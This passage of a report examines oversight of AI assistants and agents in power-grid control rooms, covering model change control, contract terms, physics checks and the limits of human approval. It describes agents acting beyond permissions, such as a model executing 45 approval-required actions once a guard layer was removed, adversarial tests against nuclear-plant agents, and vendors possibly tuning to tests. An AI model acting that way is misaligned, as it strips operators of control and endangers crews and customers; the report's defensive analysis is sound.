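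The drafting team's reasoning about containers is more relevant to hosted models than its treatment of antivirus software. The team didn't want changes to escape authorization just because an application is no longer "installed" on a particular machine, and the same reasoning can be applied to a hosted model. For antivirus software, changing how it gets updates is in scope, but updating its list of known threats is not. A vendor could argue that a new model version is likewise routine content. That analogy is weak because a new model version can change any answer the assistant gives, whereas a new threat list changes only which files the antivirus software blocks.

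### A baseline for an assistant

A useful baseline would cover what determines an assistant's recommendations and actions. Some of this information has to come from the vendor.

| Item | What the utility would record | What the vendor can supply | What it can't, or often won't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, not a label such as "latest" | A fixed version for a limited time, with notice of its retirement | A full account of how a new version behaves differently |
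| Instructions | The full system prompt and its date | The prompt it wrote, perhaps in confidence | Any instructions or filters that the model's developer adds |
| Tools | Each tool's description, and what it can read and change | A complete list, with a warning before it adds one | A guarantee of how the model will use them |
| Data sources | Each source, who can write to it, and the current version of each procedure | A list of the sources the product can connect to | Knowledge of which of the utility's documents are out of date |
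| Regression tests | The test cases, acceptable answers and results for each version | Results of its own tests | Tests based on this utility's equipment and procedures |

The baseline should include the tool descriptions because the model uses them to choose a tool. Rewording a description can change what an agent does, even if the tool stays the same.

A regression test reruns a fixed set of cases after a change to see whether anything got worse. A utility could take 150 alarm lists from past storms and have experienced operators mark the alarms that any summary must mention. Because an LLM's answers vary, staff would run each case several times and compare how often the old and new versions pass. They should include a few documents with planted instructions to check that the new version is no easier to mislead. They should also withhold some cases from the vendor, which might otherwise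 tune the product to pass them. The number of cases needed depends on how much authority the assistant has.

An assistant's behavior can change even when its version is fixed, because the provider can change its filters, its hardware or the software around the model and keep the version name. The utility should run the tests on a schedule as well as after announced changes. Nightly tests would be reasonable for a hosted product, since 150 questions cost little to run. CIP-010's 35-day interval would leave operators exposed to an unannounced change for up to five weeks.

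An old version may be easier to attack than its replacement, and the provider will eventually withdraw it. The utility can run both versions side by side for a few weeks, with operators using only the old one, so that it has time to test the new one without falling far behind.

The CIP-010-5 drafting team considered a longer mandatory list and rejected it because it would need revising as technology changed. The same objection is reasonable for a requirement based on the table. NERC could follow the team's pattern by writing a single requirement to authorize changes that alter what an AI tool can do or is likely to recommend, with the five items as examples of evidence. The software could record most of them automatically with each answer, which would save paperwork and help investigators.

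### Contract terms

CIP-013 requires utilities with high- or medium-impact systems to have a plan for managing supply chain risk. For purchases for those systems, the plan must address notice of security incidents, coordinated responses to them, notice when a vendor's employee should lose access, disclosure of known vulnerabilities, checks on software integrity, and controls on remote access. The required topics do not include bad advice from a product that is working as designed.

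CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend terms under which the vendor discloses any AI in its products, supplies a software bill of materials (a list of a product's components) and explains where the models run. These terms are necessary because some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. NERC cautions in its guideline that most vendors still find it hard to produce a credible bill of materials. Even a complete one wouldn't describe how a model behaves.

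The vendor should also notify customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This is probably the most valuable term, but it needs a precise trigger because every LLM gives some wrong answers. A contract might require notice within 24 hours if the vendor can reproduce a false statement about whether equipment is energized, or if an agent uses a tool it isn't permitted to use.

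The two agencies advise a policy that states where the vendor stores operational data, how the data is transmitted and how the vendor encrypts it. A utility may also want to forbid training on that data, since a model can retain measurements that would otherwise be kept only briefly. The agencies are less firm about working without the vendor's cloud, advising utilities only to ask whether the product can run on their premises or without continuous internet access.

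Finally, the contract should give the utility control of an off switch for particular AI features and state when the utility can use it. The contract should also specify that the rest of the product will keep working with the AI off and that later updates won't turn the features back on.

The agencies' list of vendor terms doesn't include advance notice of model updates or the right to stay on the old version while testing the new one. Without those two terms, a utility can't use a regression test to stop a bad update before it reaches operators.

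CIP-010-4 doesn't require utilities to renegotiate existing contracts when they apply its software-source check, and NERC's guideline acknowledges that old terms may have to remain in force for a while. A vendor that adds an assistant to a product bought in 2023 may therefore owe the utility none of these commitments. The guideline lists a change in the product as a reason to review the contract, and a new AI feature should qualify. It also advises against purchases without a contract, such as those made by credit card. An engineer who subscribes to a chatbot that way accepts the provider's standard terms.

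### Project 2025-06

In *Order No. 912* (2025), FERC directed NERC to close gaps in the supply chain rules on how utilities assess vendors and products, though not with AI in mind. NERC is drafting CIP-013-4 and CIP-010-6 in response, under Project 2025-06. Under the spring drafts described in *2025-06 Project Update* (Johnson, 2026), a utility would have to reassess a product before deploying it in a high-impact system if its latest risk assessment was more than 24 months old, or more than 36 months old for a medium-impact system. The utility would also have to reassess products periodically after deployment, and to document, track and respond to the risks it finds.

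The 24-month deadline does little for hosted products, because a vendor may replace its model several times in that period. Reassessment after deployment is more useful because events as well as dates can trigger it, and a utility could list a new model version as one of those events. The drafts also emphasize specific products more than the current rules, which focus on vendors. This is useful when a long-trusted manufacturer adds another company's model to its equipment.

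The drafts would extend CIP-013, and the software-source check in CIP-010, to Protected Cyber Assets (the other devices inside a control system's perimeter). An on-site alarm summarizer may well be one. CIP-010-4 doesn't require a utility to verify the source of such a device's software, including any downloaded model, but CIP-010-6 would. The revision leaves the rest of change control as it is in CIP-010-5, so a hosted model could still change without authorization. Devices bought before the new rules take effect would not need a procurement assessment.

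Fortress Information Security's *NERC CIP-013-4 and the Next Wave of Supply Chain Risk* describes the changes as proposals. NERC planned the comment and ballot period for May 26 to July 9, 2026, and has until May 21, 2027, to finish. When FERC ordered the original CIP-013 in 2016, it allowed only a year, which Energy Central's *FERC orders major changes in CIP-013* calls "lightning fast by NERC standards". The new versions would take effect about 18 months after approval, so probably not before 2029.

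## Fixed limits and physics checks on proposed actions

Careful testing of model updates makes bad suggestions rarer, but some will still get through, just as tired operators and faulty scripts sometimes send bad commands. Engineers have long guarded against such errors by limiting what any controller can do, whoever gives the order. Devices at the substation or plant enforce some of these limits. Software in the control center can add another check by calculating how a proposed action would affect the grid before sending the command.

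### Interlocks, relays and safety instrumented systems

An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions hold, no matter who sent the command. For example, a high-voltage disconnect switch usually can't interrupt a heavy current safely, so an interlock keeps it from opening until the circuit breaker next to it is open. Another interlock keeps a grounding switch from closing onto a live conductor. Some interlocks are purely mechanical. In one type, the operator needs a key to work the next device, and the key comes out of its lock only when the breaker is open. Other interlocks use wiring or logic in a local controller.

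Protective relays, which trip breakers during a fault, work without the control center because they take readings from their own instruments at the substation.

Power plants, refineries and some waterworks also have safety instrumented systems. Each consists of a sensor, a logic controller and a device such as a shutoff valve, all separate from the equipment that normally runs the process. Engineers specify the system's required reliability as a safety integrity level. Suppose an agent at a waterworks confuses two units of measurement and requests ten times the normal chlorine dose. The ordinary controller should reject any target above a fixed maximum. If it doesn't, a separate chlorine sensor should trigger a shutdown of the dosing pump. A small waterworks can get much of the same protection by buying a pump that is too small to deliver a dangerous dose.

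These devices prevent damage and injury, but they don't stop every bad decision. Interlocks will let an operator or agent open a healthy line even at the worst possible moment, because doing so breaks no rule at that substation.

### Keeping the safeguards independent

A safeguard is useful only if the mistake that causes a bad command can't also disable it. An agent that overestimates how much power a line can carry might raise the flow and then, if it had access, raise the current at which the relay trips. Agents used in operations should therefore have no permission to change relay settings, interlock logic or safety controllers. An engineer can still use an assistant such as EPRI's Raphson offline to draft new relay settings, then test them before a technician loads them.

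The same restriction should cover bypasses. Technicians sometimes switch off a safety function for an hour to test a sensor, and an agent managing maintenance could switch off the wrong one or fail to restore it. Many safety controllers have a physical key that blocks changes unless someone turns it to the programming position. In 2017, intruders loaded malware onto the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, where someone had left the key in that position.

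The safeguard also needs its own sensors, because a faulty shared sensor would mislead both the agent and the safeguard. For the same reason, a second language model that reads the same documents is a poor safeguard. Adversarial tests in *NRT-Bench* (2026) caused teams of language models running a simulated nuclear plant to lose critical safety functions. Real reactors have automatic shutdown systems that don't need the operators' agreement, and an agent shouldn't be able to overrule such systems.

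### The N-1 rule

Control centers use the N-1 rule to judge whether it is safe to open a healthy line. Under this rule, the grid must survive the loss of any one of the N elements in service, such as a line, transformer or generator. NERC's standards require grid operators to plan and operate this way.

Suppose three equal parallel lines, each limited to 100 MW, together carry 180 MW to a city, and an agent proposes opening one for maintenance.

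| Lines in service | Total transfer | Flow on each line | Flow on each remaining line if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 180 MW | 60 MW | 90 MW, within the limit |
| Two | 180 MW | 90 MW | 180 MW, far over the limit |
| Two | 100 MW | 50 MW | 100 MW, just at the limit |

Opening the line leaves 90 MW on each of the other two, which is safe only while both stay in service. If one fails, the last has to carry all 180 MW. The transfer must therefore fall to 100 MW before the line is opened, for instance by generating more power near the city and less far away.

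The sequence of steps matters too. If the agent opens the line first and reduces the transfer afterward, the grid ends up in the same safe state but spends some time in an unsafe one. A check of only the final state would pass either sequence, so the software has to test every step of a switching order.

In real networks, parallel lines rarely share power equally, and many have a higher emergency rating that allows them to carry extra power for a short time while operators reduce the flow. An operator might therefore accept somewhat more than 100 MW in this example, if they could reduce the flow fast enough. Working out the flows in a real network takes a power-flow solver, a program that calculates the voltage at each connection point (a bus) and the flow on each line.

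### When the meters are wrong

Now suppose the operators have reduced the transfer, and the meters show 100 MW when the true flow is 140 MW. The check calculates that each of the two remaining lines carries 50 MW and that one would carry 100 MW if the other failed, so it approves the action. In fact each line carries 70 MW, and a second failure would put 140 MW on a line limited to 100 MW.

Nobody gets a warning, because 70 MW on each line is within the limit. If the second line fails, the last one overheats and sags, and it may touch a tree or its relay may trip it. Tripping the line protects it but cuts off the city's supply, so local protection can't make up for a failed N-1 check.

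Such errors can occur without an attacker. Someone may enter the wrong scaling factor for a set of meters, or a reading may be an hour old. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, the state estimator at a regional coordinator in the Midwest failed to produce a usable result for hours, partly because it lacked the correct status of lines that had tripped.

State estimation catches some bad readings by comparing meters with one another. If meters in the city show 140 MW arriving, the disagreement reveals the error. Estimation is less reliable where there are few meters or where one mistake affects all of them in the same way. Rafy (2026) shows in *TwinGridShield* that a physics check on an agent's actions is only as sound as its measurements and line ratings. Xia (2026) concludes in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* that a check that shares the agent's data gives no independent assurance.

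If the true flow may be 40% above the reading, a check that relied on a safety margin would have to hold the metered transfer to about 71 MW, and the utility would lose more than a quarter of the capacity whenever the meters were right. It would be better to confirm the flow with a reading that reaches the check by another route, such as the billing meters at the city's end. The check should also reject the action if a reading is missing or out of date, or if the solver finds no solution.

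### Pairing a language model with a solver

Language models can't be trusted to do these calculations, and a convincing explanation doesn't prove that the numbers are right. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) gives the example of a well-argued relay setting that would trip the wrong breakers. A person skimming the explanation or another language model judging it would miss the error, which shows up only when a program recalculates the result.

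Most research systems therefore give the model a solver as a tool, so the model only has to set up the calculation and explain the result. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes the Argonne agent, which finds the cheapest way to run generators within the grid's limits and studies single outages. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one agent plans fixes for an overloaded network and another checks them on a copy of the network.

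PowerAgentBench is a pair of tests for such agents. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) covers the steady state, meaning the flows once the grid has settled, and *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) covers the seconds after a disturbance. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes the system closest to a control-room assistant, which is built around a model of the Greek transmission network.

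| System | Network | Task | Models | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridMind | Test networks of up to 300 buses; this result is for 118 | Find the cheapest safe generator schedule | Six, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% for all six |
| Grid-Agent | Three test networks, the largest with 69 buses | Clear overloads, bad voltages and disconnections | Six GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 models | 100% for four models; 63% and 44% for two small ones |
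| PowerAgentBench-SS | 39 buses | Find the 20 worst of 1,035 double outages, with 80 checks allowed | GPT-5.5 and three locally run models | 30% of the 20 for GPT-5.5; 1% to 8% for the others |
| PowerAgentBench-Dyn, model repair | One solar plant | Correct four control settings so that the plant's model passes eight tests | Three Claude models | 10 of 10 runs for two; 9 of 10 for the smallest |
| PowerAgentBench-Dyn, fault screening | A small test network | Pick and simulate the three worst of ten short circuits, then test remedies | Six, from four developers | 100% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro; 70% to 90% for three Claude models; 0% for a small Qwen model |
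| Greek digital twin | 35 buses | Answer operators' requests using nine tools | Mistral-Nemo 12B in the main test | 93.7% of 590 runs |

All of these results come from simulations. The Greek system used past measurements from the real grid but was not connected to live controls. The networks are also small. In Grid-Agent, Zhang and colleagues expect that transmission networks with thousands of buses would be too much for a single planning agent. However, developers have since released stronger models than any in the table, so the scores probably understate what a current model could do on the same tasks.

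### What the success rates leave out

Some of the perfect scores mean less than they seem to. In a sample run from Jin and colleagues, GridMind reports that the solver converged (reached a solution) and that no limits were violated. But the listed generation is 373.6 MW below the 4,242 MW of demand, when it should be slightly above demand to cover losses. The agent usefully pointed out the gap and suggested that it might come from how the program counts load or generation, but an automatic check that looked only for "converged" would have accepted the result.

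In Grid-Agent, a plan succeeds when no overload, voltage violation or disconnection remains. The agent could meet this standard by placing new batteries anywhere, which no operator can do in an emergency. The standard also leaves out the N-1 rule, so a checker that applied it would approve opening the line in the example above, with 90 MW on each of the others. Grid-Agent can undo a failed plan because it works on a copy of the network, but on the real grid, closing a breaker again doesn't undo the outage caused by opening it. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) rates Grid-Agent's verification step as "partial" and GridMind's as only "implicit".

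A solver also can't reveal problems in cases that aren't run. PowerAgentBench-SS tests how well an agent chooses cases by letting it check only 80 of the 1,035 double outages. GPT-5.5 used all 80 checks and found, on average, about six of the 20 worst cases. A simple script that started with the most heavily loaded lines found about ten. The agents' tools included the same ranking of lines by load, so GPT-5.5 could have matched the script by following it.

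Mylonas and colleagues use the term "false-safe" for a conclusion, made without a supporting calculation, that an unsafe state is secure or that a dangerous outage can be dismissed. Control rooms should worry about this error most. The researchers' solver is simplified and ignores voltage, so even an agent that checked every case could miss a voltage collapse. The limit of 80 is also somewhat artificial, because the benchmark calculates all 1,035 cases anyway to score the answers. A utility should also calculate every case wherever it can and leave the model to explain the results.

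GridMind's outage study also suggests leaving fewer decisions to the model. Five of the six models produced the same list of the five most critical lines in the 118-bus network, with a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini's list differed by one line and had a worst overload of 165%. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer to check the lists against, and they attributed the difference to how the models reason. Ordinary code that sorted a complete set of solver results would have produced the same list every time.

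Agents did better in PowerAgentBench-Dyn, although the prompt set out the seven steps to follow. The task is a fair test of judgment because the longest fault isn't always the worst. A 160-millisecond short circuit on one line made the network unstable, while 200-millisecond faults on two other lines did not. Most failed runs by the weaker models came from trouble operating the simulation software, which is at least easy to notice.

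Errors are harder to notice when the software runs smoothly. *PowerBench* (2026) found that several leading models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled to analyze several together. Many of the failures came after the model had retrieved the evidence it needed. Feedback doesn't fix every error. *Grid-Mind* (2026), which is separate from Argonne's similarly named system, uses solvers to study new grid connections and passed 49 of 56 self-correction tests.

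### Rules outside the model

The Greek digital twin is the best evidence that ordinary code can hold a model to fixed rules. Every tool call passes through a software layer that the model can't bypass. The layer runs only approved tools, limits the number of steps and requires an operator's approval for certain actions. It also fills in the numbers in each answer from the tools' results, so the model doesn't generate them. These rules held in all 1,416 runs of a comparison of four models. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the layer, the same model carried out all 45 actions that required approval without obtaining it, and only 39% of its answers had numbers that the data supported. The checks added 12 to 16 milliseconds to a request that took about two seconds.

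This result is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about switching. The actions that needed approval were new forecasts and simulations of line outages, none of which would have opened a breaker.

The rules also didn't ensure that the model chose the right calculation. In 11 runs it chose the wrong data or settings, for example the solar forecast when the operator had asked about wind, or the neighboring hour for a power-flow study. In three others it proposed simulating the loss of one line when the operator had named two. The figures in such answers are correct, but for a different calculation from the one the operator requested. Each answer shows which tool and settings the model used, so an attentive operator could catch the error.

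The network model spreads the measured total demand equally over its 20 loads, although real demand is never that even. A line that is close to its limit in reality could therefore look lightly loaded in the simulation, even though every number in the answer comes from the solver.

If the solver fails to reach a solution, the system reports that no assessment is available. This design is worth copying because a carelessly written program might count the violations in an empty result and report zero.

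### What a solver can't check

A power-flow solver doesn't model whether people are working on a line. Suppose one of the three lines to the city is out of service because a crew is working on it. Putting it back would lower the flow on the other two and restore N-1 security, so the solver's results would show closing the breaker as an improvement, even though it could kill the crew. Only the safety hold in the EMS, the grounding equipment on the line and the crew's confirmation that everyone is clear protect against this, and an agent shouldn't be able to remove the hold.

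Wrong labels can also make the solver check the wrong line. If a substation was rebuilt and nobody updated the drawings, "breaker 12" may belong to one line in the computer model and to another in the yard. The solver then approves opening the first line, but the command opens the second. A better solver or language model can't detect this from the same drawings. Someone has to compare the label with the equipment, or watch the measured flow and stop if the wrong line goes to zero.

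A misread request can also pass every check. An operator might ask whether a line can be taken out of service at 2 p.m. tomorrow, when demand peaks, and the agent might test 2 a.m. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* that code can run correctly but solve a different problem from the one intended. Mixed units and a forgotten constraint have the same effect. Meng, Liu and colleagues add that a power-flow result can't show whether the grid stays stable after a disturbance, and that a solver's failure to converge doesn't prove a state is physically impossible.

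The software can reduce the risk of a misread request by restating it in a fixed form before running anything. The restatement takes the equipment, time and action from the actual tool call, not from the model's summary. If a person still has to approve the action, they can at least see what the solver tested.

Another option is to keep the agent from composing its own commands. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that agents hand changes to "playbooks", fixed sequences of steps that people have already reviewed and tested. A playbook for returning a line to service could halt until the crew has confirmed that the line is clear. Playbooks work well for routine switching but are less useful in an unusual emergency that nobody has written one for. The agent can also still choose the wrong playbook or name the wrong line.

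### Falling back to manual operation

When a check fails or the assistant stops working, people have to be able to carry on without it. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 21448, a standard under which engineers define the conditions a system can handle, detect when it has left them and switch to a safe fallback. For a grid agent, those conditions could include fresh measurements, a working solver and no more than a set number of lines out of service. The software that detects when the conditions no longer hold should be separate from the agent, because the agent may not recognize this itself.

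The first fallback is an operator working in the EMS without the assistant. If the EMS or its communications have failed too, the control center has to phone staff in the substations, who operate the breakers from local panels. Switching a panel from "remote" to "local" also blocks commands from the control center, including an agent's. Manual operation can work on a large scale. In December 2015, after intruders opened breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors, crews restored power within hours, largely by driving to substations and closing breakers by hand.

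If an agent stops after step six of an eleven-step switching order, it may leave the grid in a state that was only meant to be temporary. The order should mark points where it is safe to stop, and the operator who takes over should confirm each breaker's position from the equipment's own signals rather than the agent's record of its actions.

A utility should let an agent take on only as much switching as the people on shift could take over. A utility with 60 unstaffed substations and eight people on call can't run all the substations by hand, and the drive to some may take an hour. If one operator with an agent comes to handle the work of three, the utility may have no real manual fallback left.

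Those people also need practice. An operator who has only reviewed an agent's switching orders for two years may be slow to write one during a storm. The utility could have operators write some routine orders themselves every month. It could also run drills in which the agent stops halfway through a job.

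## What human approval requires

Fixed limits and physics checks miss some errors, such as a study of the wrong hour or a plan to energize a line while a crew is still working on it. Utilities and vendors often say that a "human in the loop" will catch these errors. That phrase covers several jobs, some much harder to do well than others.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | The person's job | Grid example | If the person does nothing |
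|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Does the work, with suggestions from the assistant | An operator writes a switching order and asks which procedure applies | Nothing happens |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects each action beforehand | An agent proposes opening a breaker and waits for an answer | Nothing happens |
| Supervision | Watches the agent work and can stop it | An agent adjusts voltage settings while an operator follows on a screen | The action goes ahead |
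| Later review | Checks a record afterward | An engineer reads a week's log of an agent's changes | The action has already taken effect |

Product labels can obscure these distinctions. If an agent will open breaker 12 in 60 seconds unless the operator cancels, the operator is supervising, even though the message may look like a request for approval. The breaker will still open if the operator is on the phone and doesn't respond. An operator who accepts a 40-step switching order with one click has approved the plan and can at most supervise the steps. Advice becomes approval if an operator carries out the assistant's drafts without first working out the switching independently.

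### What the December 2025 guide asks for

CISA and ASD's ACSC never define "human in the loop". They advise owners to limit AI's active control of OT when no person is in the loop, and to involve operators and engineers in decisions, especially about critical operations. For "passive" AI, which only makes recommendations, they suggest using the existing change management process, in which someone has to approve each change. That works for a recommendation to replace a transformer's cooling fan next month, but it is too slow for an operator who has five minutes to relieve an overloaded line.

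CISA and ASD's ACSC give vaguer advice on "active" AI, which directly influences control. They urge caution and recommend intervention points based on safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state. At such a point, the agent might wait for the operator's approval, or it might continue under supervision, with an alarm alerting the operator, who could then stop it. The agencies don't specify how much time the operator should have, what they should be able to see, or whether they may approve actions in batches.

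The agencies are firmer about LLMs, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. But they do not say whether a model makes such a decision when it drafts a switching order and a person approves it.

The EU AI Act is more specific about the human overseer. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions. Warning overseers about this bias doesn't remove it. The Act also doesn't require any particular one of the four arrangements.

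### Certified operators and their authority

In a North American control room, the approver would usually be a certified system operator. NERC's standard PER-003 requires the companies that operate transmission, balance supply and demand or coordinate reliability to staff their real-time desks with NERC-certified operators. Operators earn the certificate by passing an exam and keep it by completing continuing education. Another NERC standard, PER-005, requires each company to train its operators in its own reliability tasks and verify that they can perform them.

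Operators also need authority to act quickly. From January 2028, AESO's *TOP 001 AB 6*, the Alberta grid operator's version of a NERC standard, will require the operator of a transmission facility to maintain reliability in its area "via its own actions or by issuing operating instructions". NERC's own TOP-001 imposes the same duty, and other companies must follow an instruction unless it would be unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible. In an emergency, an operator may have to cut off customers within minutes to save the rest of the grid, with no time to consult an executive.

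These rules require a qualified person to be at the desk, but not to approve each action. A company's "own actions" could include what its software does. A utility could therefore argue that it complies if a certified operator sits at the desk while an AI agent does the switching.

A certificate also does not show that its holder can spot a plausible mistake in a model's draft. A utility can address this under the existing rules by adding "review an assistant's switching orders" to its list of reliability tasks. It would then have to train operators for that work and verify that they can do it.

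### NERC's 2024 white paper

NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations in November 2024. *AI and Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2025 commentary from Energy Central, predicted that the power industry would soon face overwhelming pressure to let AI make operational decisions, and credited NERC with acknowledging this. NERC's white paper created no duties, so utilities could still decide for themselves what approval should involve.

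In August 2025 ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, described machine learning as support for its operators. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents real-time recommendations as a way to make better-informed and faster decisions in critical moments. The operator still makes the decision, but has the least time to check a recommendation in those moments. The guide from CISA and ASD's ACSC followed in December. In March 2026 Texas RE (2026) put examples of AI in grid operations, and ways to reduce their risks, on the agenda of a public session.

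### Time to review 300 recommendations

Human approval is meant to prevent harm by having a person review every proposed action before it happens and reject the bad ones. This works only if the reviewer has time to look, information that doesn't come from the assistant, the skill to notice an error and the freedom to refuse.

Time is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose an assistant makes 300 recommendations in a 12-hour shift and 1% of them, or three, are wrong. Reviewing them all at two minutes each takes ten hours, which leaves the operator two hours for phone calls, switching and everything else. Two minutes is not a high estimate, since the figures Khuhro gives for CAISO work out to about 3.4 minutes of analysts' time per outage request.

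| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Errors missed per shift | Errors missed per year, with two shifts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 | 219 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 657 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1,095 |

Many of the missed errors would be harmless, such as an outdated form number. But even the best reviewer in the table misses about one error every three shifts, and the utility can't control whether that error is a harmless one.

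The workload looks heavy by the standards of other control rooms. ISA-18.2, an engineering standard for alarm systems in process plants, treats about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator and about two as the most an operator can sustain. The assistant in the example produces more than four recommendations every ten minutes. The comparison is rough because some recommendations need less thought than an alarm.

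Averages also don't show the worst hours. If a storm brings 60 recommendations in one hour and reviewing them takes two hours, the grid will have changed before the operator reaches the end of the queue. Operators at process plants have faced much heavier loads. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in about 11 minutes.

CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group on AI in grid operation that named data overload and operators' cognitive load among the problems AI might help with. An assistant can help by replacing a long list with a short one, but it adds work if the operator has to check the short list against the long one.

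Some grid events happen too fast for human approval. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) describes events in which more than 1,000 MW of computing load disappeared from the grid within seconds, faster than operators can respond. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* makes the same point about sudden changes at data centers and cryptocurrency mines. Work that allows more time is also becoming more demanding. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC's John Moura said in June 2026 that system operators and generators face demands they weren't designed to meet "at this scale and pace".

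A utility could assign a second reviewer. If each of two people independently caught 90% of errors, together they would miss 0.03 errors per shift, and this would take 20 hours of work. However, two operators with the same training who look at the same screen tend to miss the same errors, so the real improvement would be smaller.

### Information that doesn't come from the assistant

In the 2003 blackout, control-room operators trusted a system that had failed. At 2:14 p.m. on August 14, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without any warning on the operators' screens. They didn't realize this for well over an hour, during which three of the company's major lines tripped. Before the first of these failures, a neighboring utility phoned about one of the three lines, which had briefly tripped and reclosed. The operators had no alarm for it, and they gave more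 weight to their screens than to this independent information and didn't conclude that their own system was at fault.

Experiments show the same pattern. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

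Professionals also follow wrong computer advice. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave 25 airline pilots in a simulator a false engine-fire warning that other instruments contradicted, and almost all of them shut down the engine. A review of medical studies by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, a smaller but still important effect.

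These studies used conventional software, mostly outside control rooms, so their percentages can't be applied to an LLM in a grid control center. They do suggest that a second source on another screen helps only if the operator uses it.

An explanation written by the assistant doesn't count as a second source, however convincing it is. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest that operators request documentation of how the AI reached its output, but they also suggest training staff to check outputs against other sensors or their own senses, which is better. For a switching order, staff could confirm a line's flow from a separate meter or phone the crew.

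The approval screen can also require a small independent check. When operators give instructions by phone, the recipient repeats the instruction and the sender confirms that the repetition is correct. Similarly, the software could require the operator to find and select the breaker on the network diagram instead of clicking "yes". The operator would then notice if the breaker was on the wrong line. This takes longer, which is another reason to keep the number of approvals low.

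### Noticing a rare error

A reviewer in the example sees 99 correct recommendations for every wrong one. People are bad at spotting things this rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. At that miss rate, the reviewer would let through 0.9 errors a shift. Checking switching orders differs from searching baggage scans, and a trained operator may do better, but a utility shouldn't assume a 90% catch rate without measuring it.

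As the assistant improves, its errors become rarer and probably harder to spot. If its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, wrong recommendations drop from three a shift to about one every three shifts. Even a reviewer who then catches only half of them misses far fewer than before. That improvement comes from the model, and the review contributes less and less to it.

Expertise helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but even experts miss many of them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time and very experienced readers 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%.

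Reviewers can also lose skill. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode the manual skills that staff need when it fails, though they also list maintaining people's training among the benefits of human oversight. Whether oversight has that benefit depends on what operators do, since they get practice at writing switching orders if they write them with the AI's advice, but not if they only approve them.

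Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation reduced. They could still fly fairly well by hand, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, planning the next step and recognizing instrument failures. The equivalent skill for a grid operator is knowing the state of the network, which a reviewer needs.

A medical study suggests such a decline could be quick. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, but in 22.4% of those they examined without it a few months later. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

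The evidence from control rooms is more reassuring. Laboratory studies had suggested that the more a task is automated, the worse people perform when the automation fails, but Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find this effect among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic simulator. This is a good reason not to treat skill loss as inevitable. However, those operators train regularly and work in crews, and the automation was conventional, so the study doesn't show how operators would perform after years of approving a language model's drafts.

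A utility can measure how often its operators catch wrong recommendations by planting some in a training simulator, mixed with correct ones at a realistic rate. The estimate will be imprecise unless the utility plants a fair number of errors. If operators catch 36 of 40, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 97%. The planted errors should resemble those the assistant actually makes, because obvious ones would inflate the measured rate.

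### Freedom to refuse

Operators have formal authority to reject a recommendation, but using it can count against them. Suppose the reviewer in the example catches 90% of the wrong recommendations and mistakenly rejects 2% of the 297 correct ones. The reviewer then rejects about nine recommendations a shift, about six of them by mistake. An operator whose objections usually turn out to be unfounded will learn to object less, and a manager who sees only the totals may conclude that the operator is the least reliable part of the process.

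Small design choices add to the pressure to accept. If the software requires a written reason for each rejection but not for an acceptance, accepting is the easier choice at the end of a long shift. An hourly target for requests processed has the same effect. The utility could instead ask for a short reason in both cases, or review a random sample of acceptances as carefully as the rejections.

After the 2003 blackout, the joint US-Canadian task force recommended shielding operators from liability and retaliation when they cut off customers under approved guidelines. Operators who reject an assistant's advice in good faith should have the same protection, even if the advice turns out to have been right. Kroposki includes "deference to expertise" among the habits of mind he presents for grid operations, and the specialist on shift should get that deference even when the assistant's advice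 differs.

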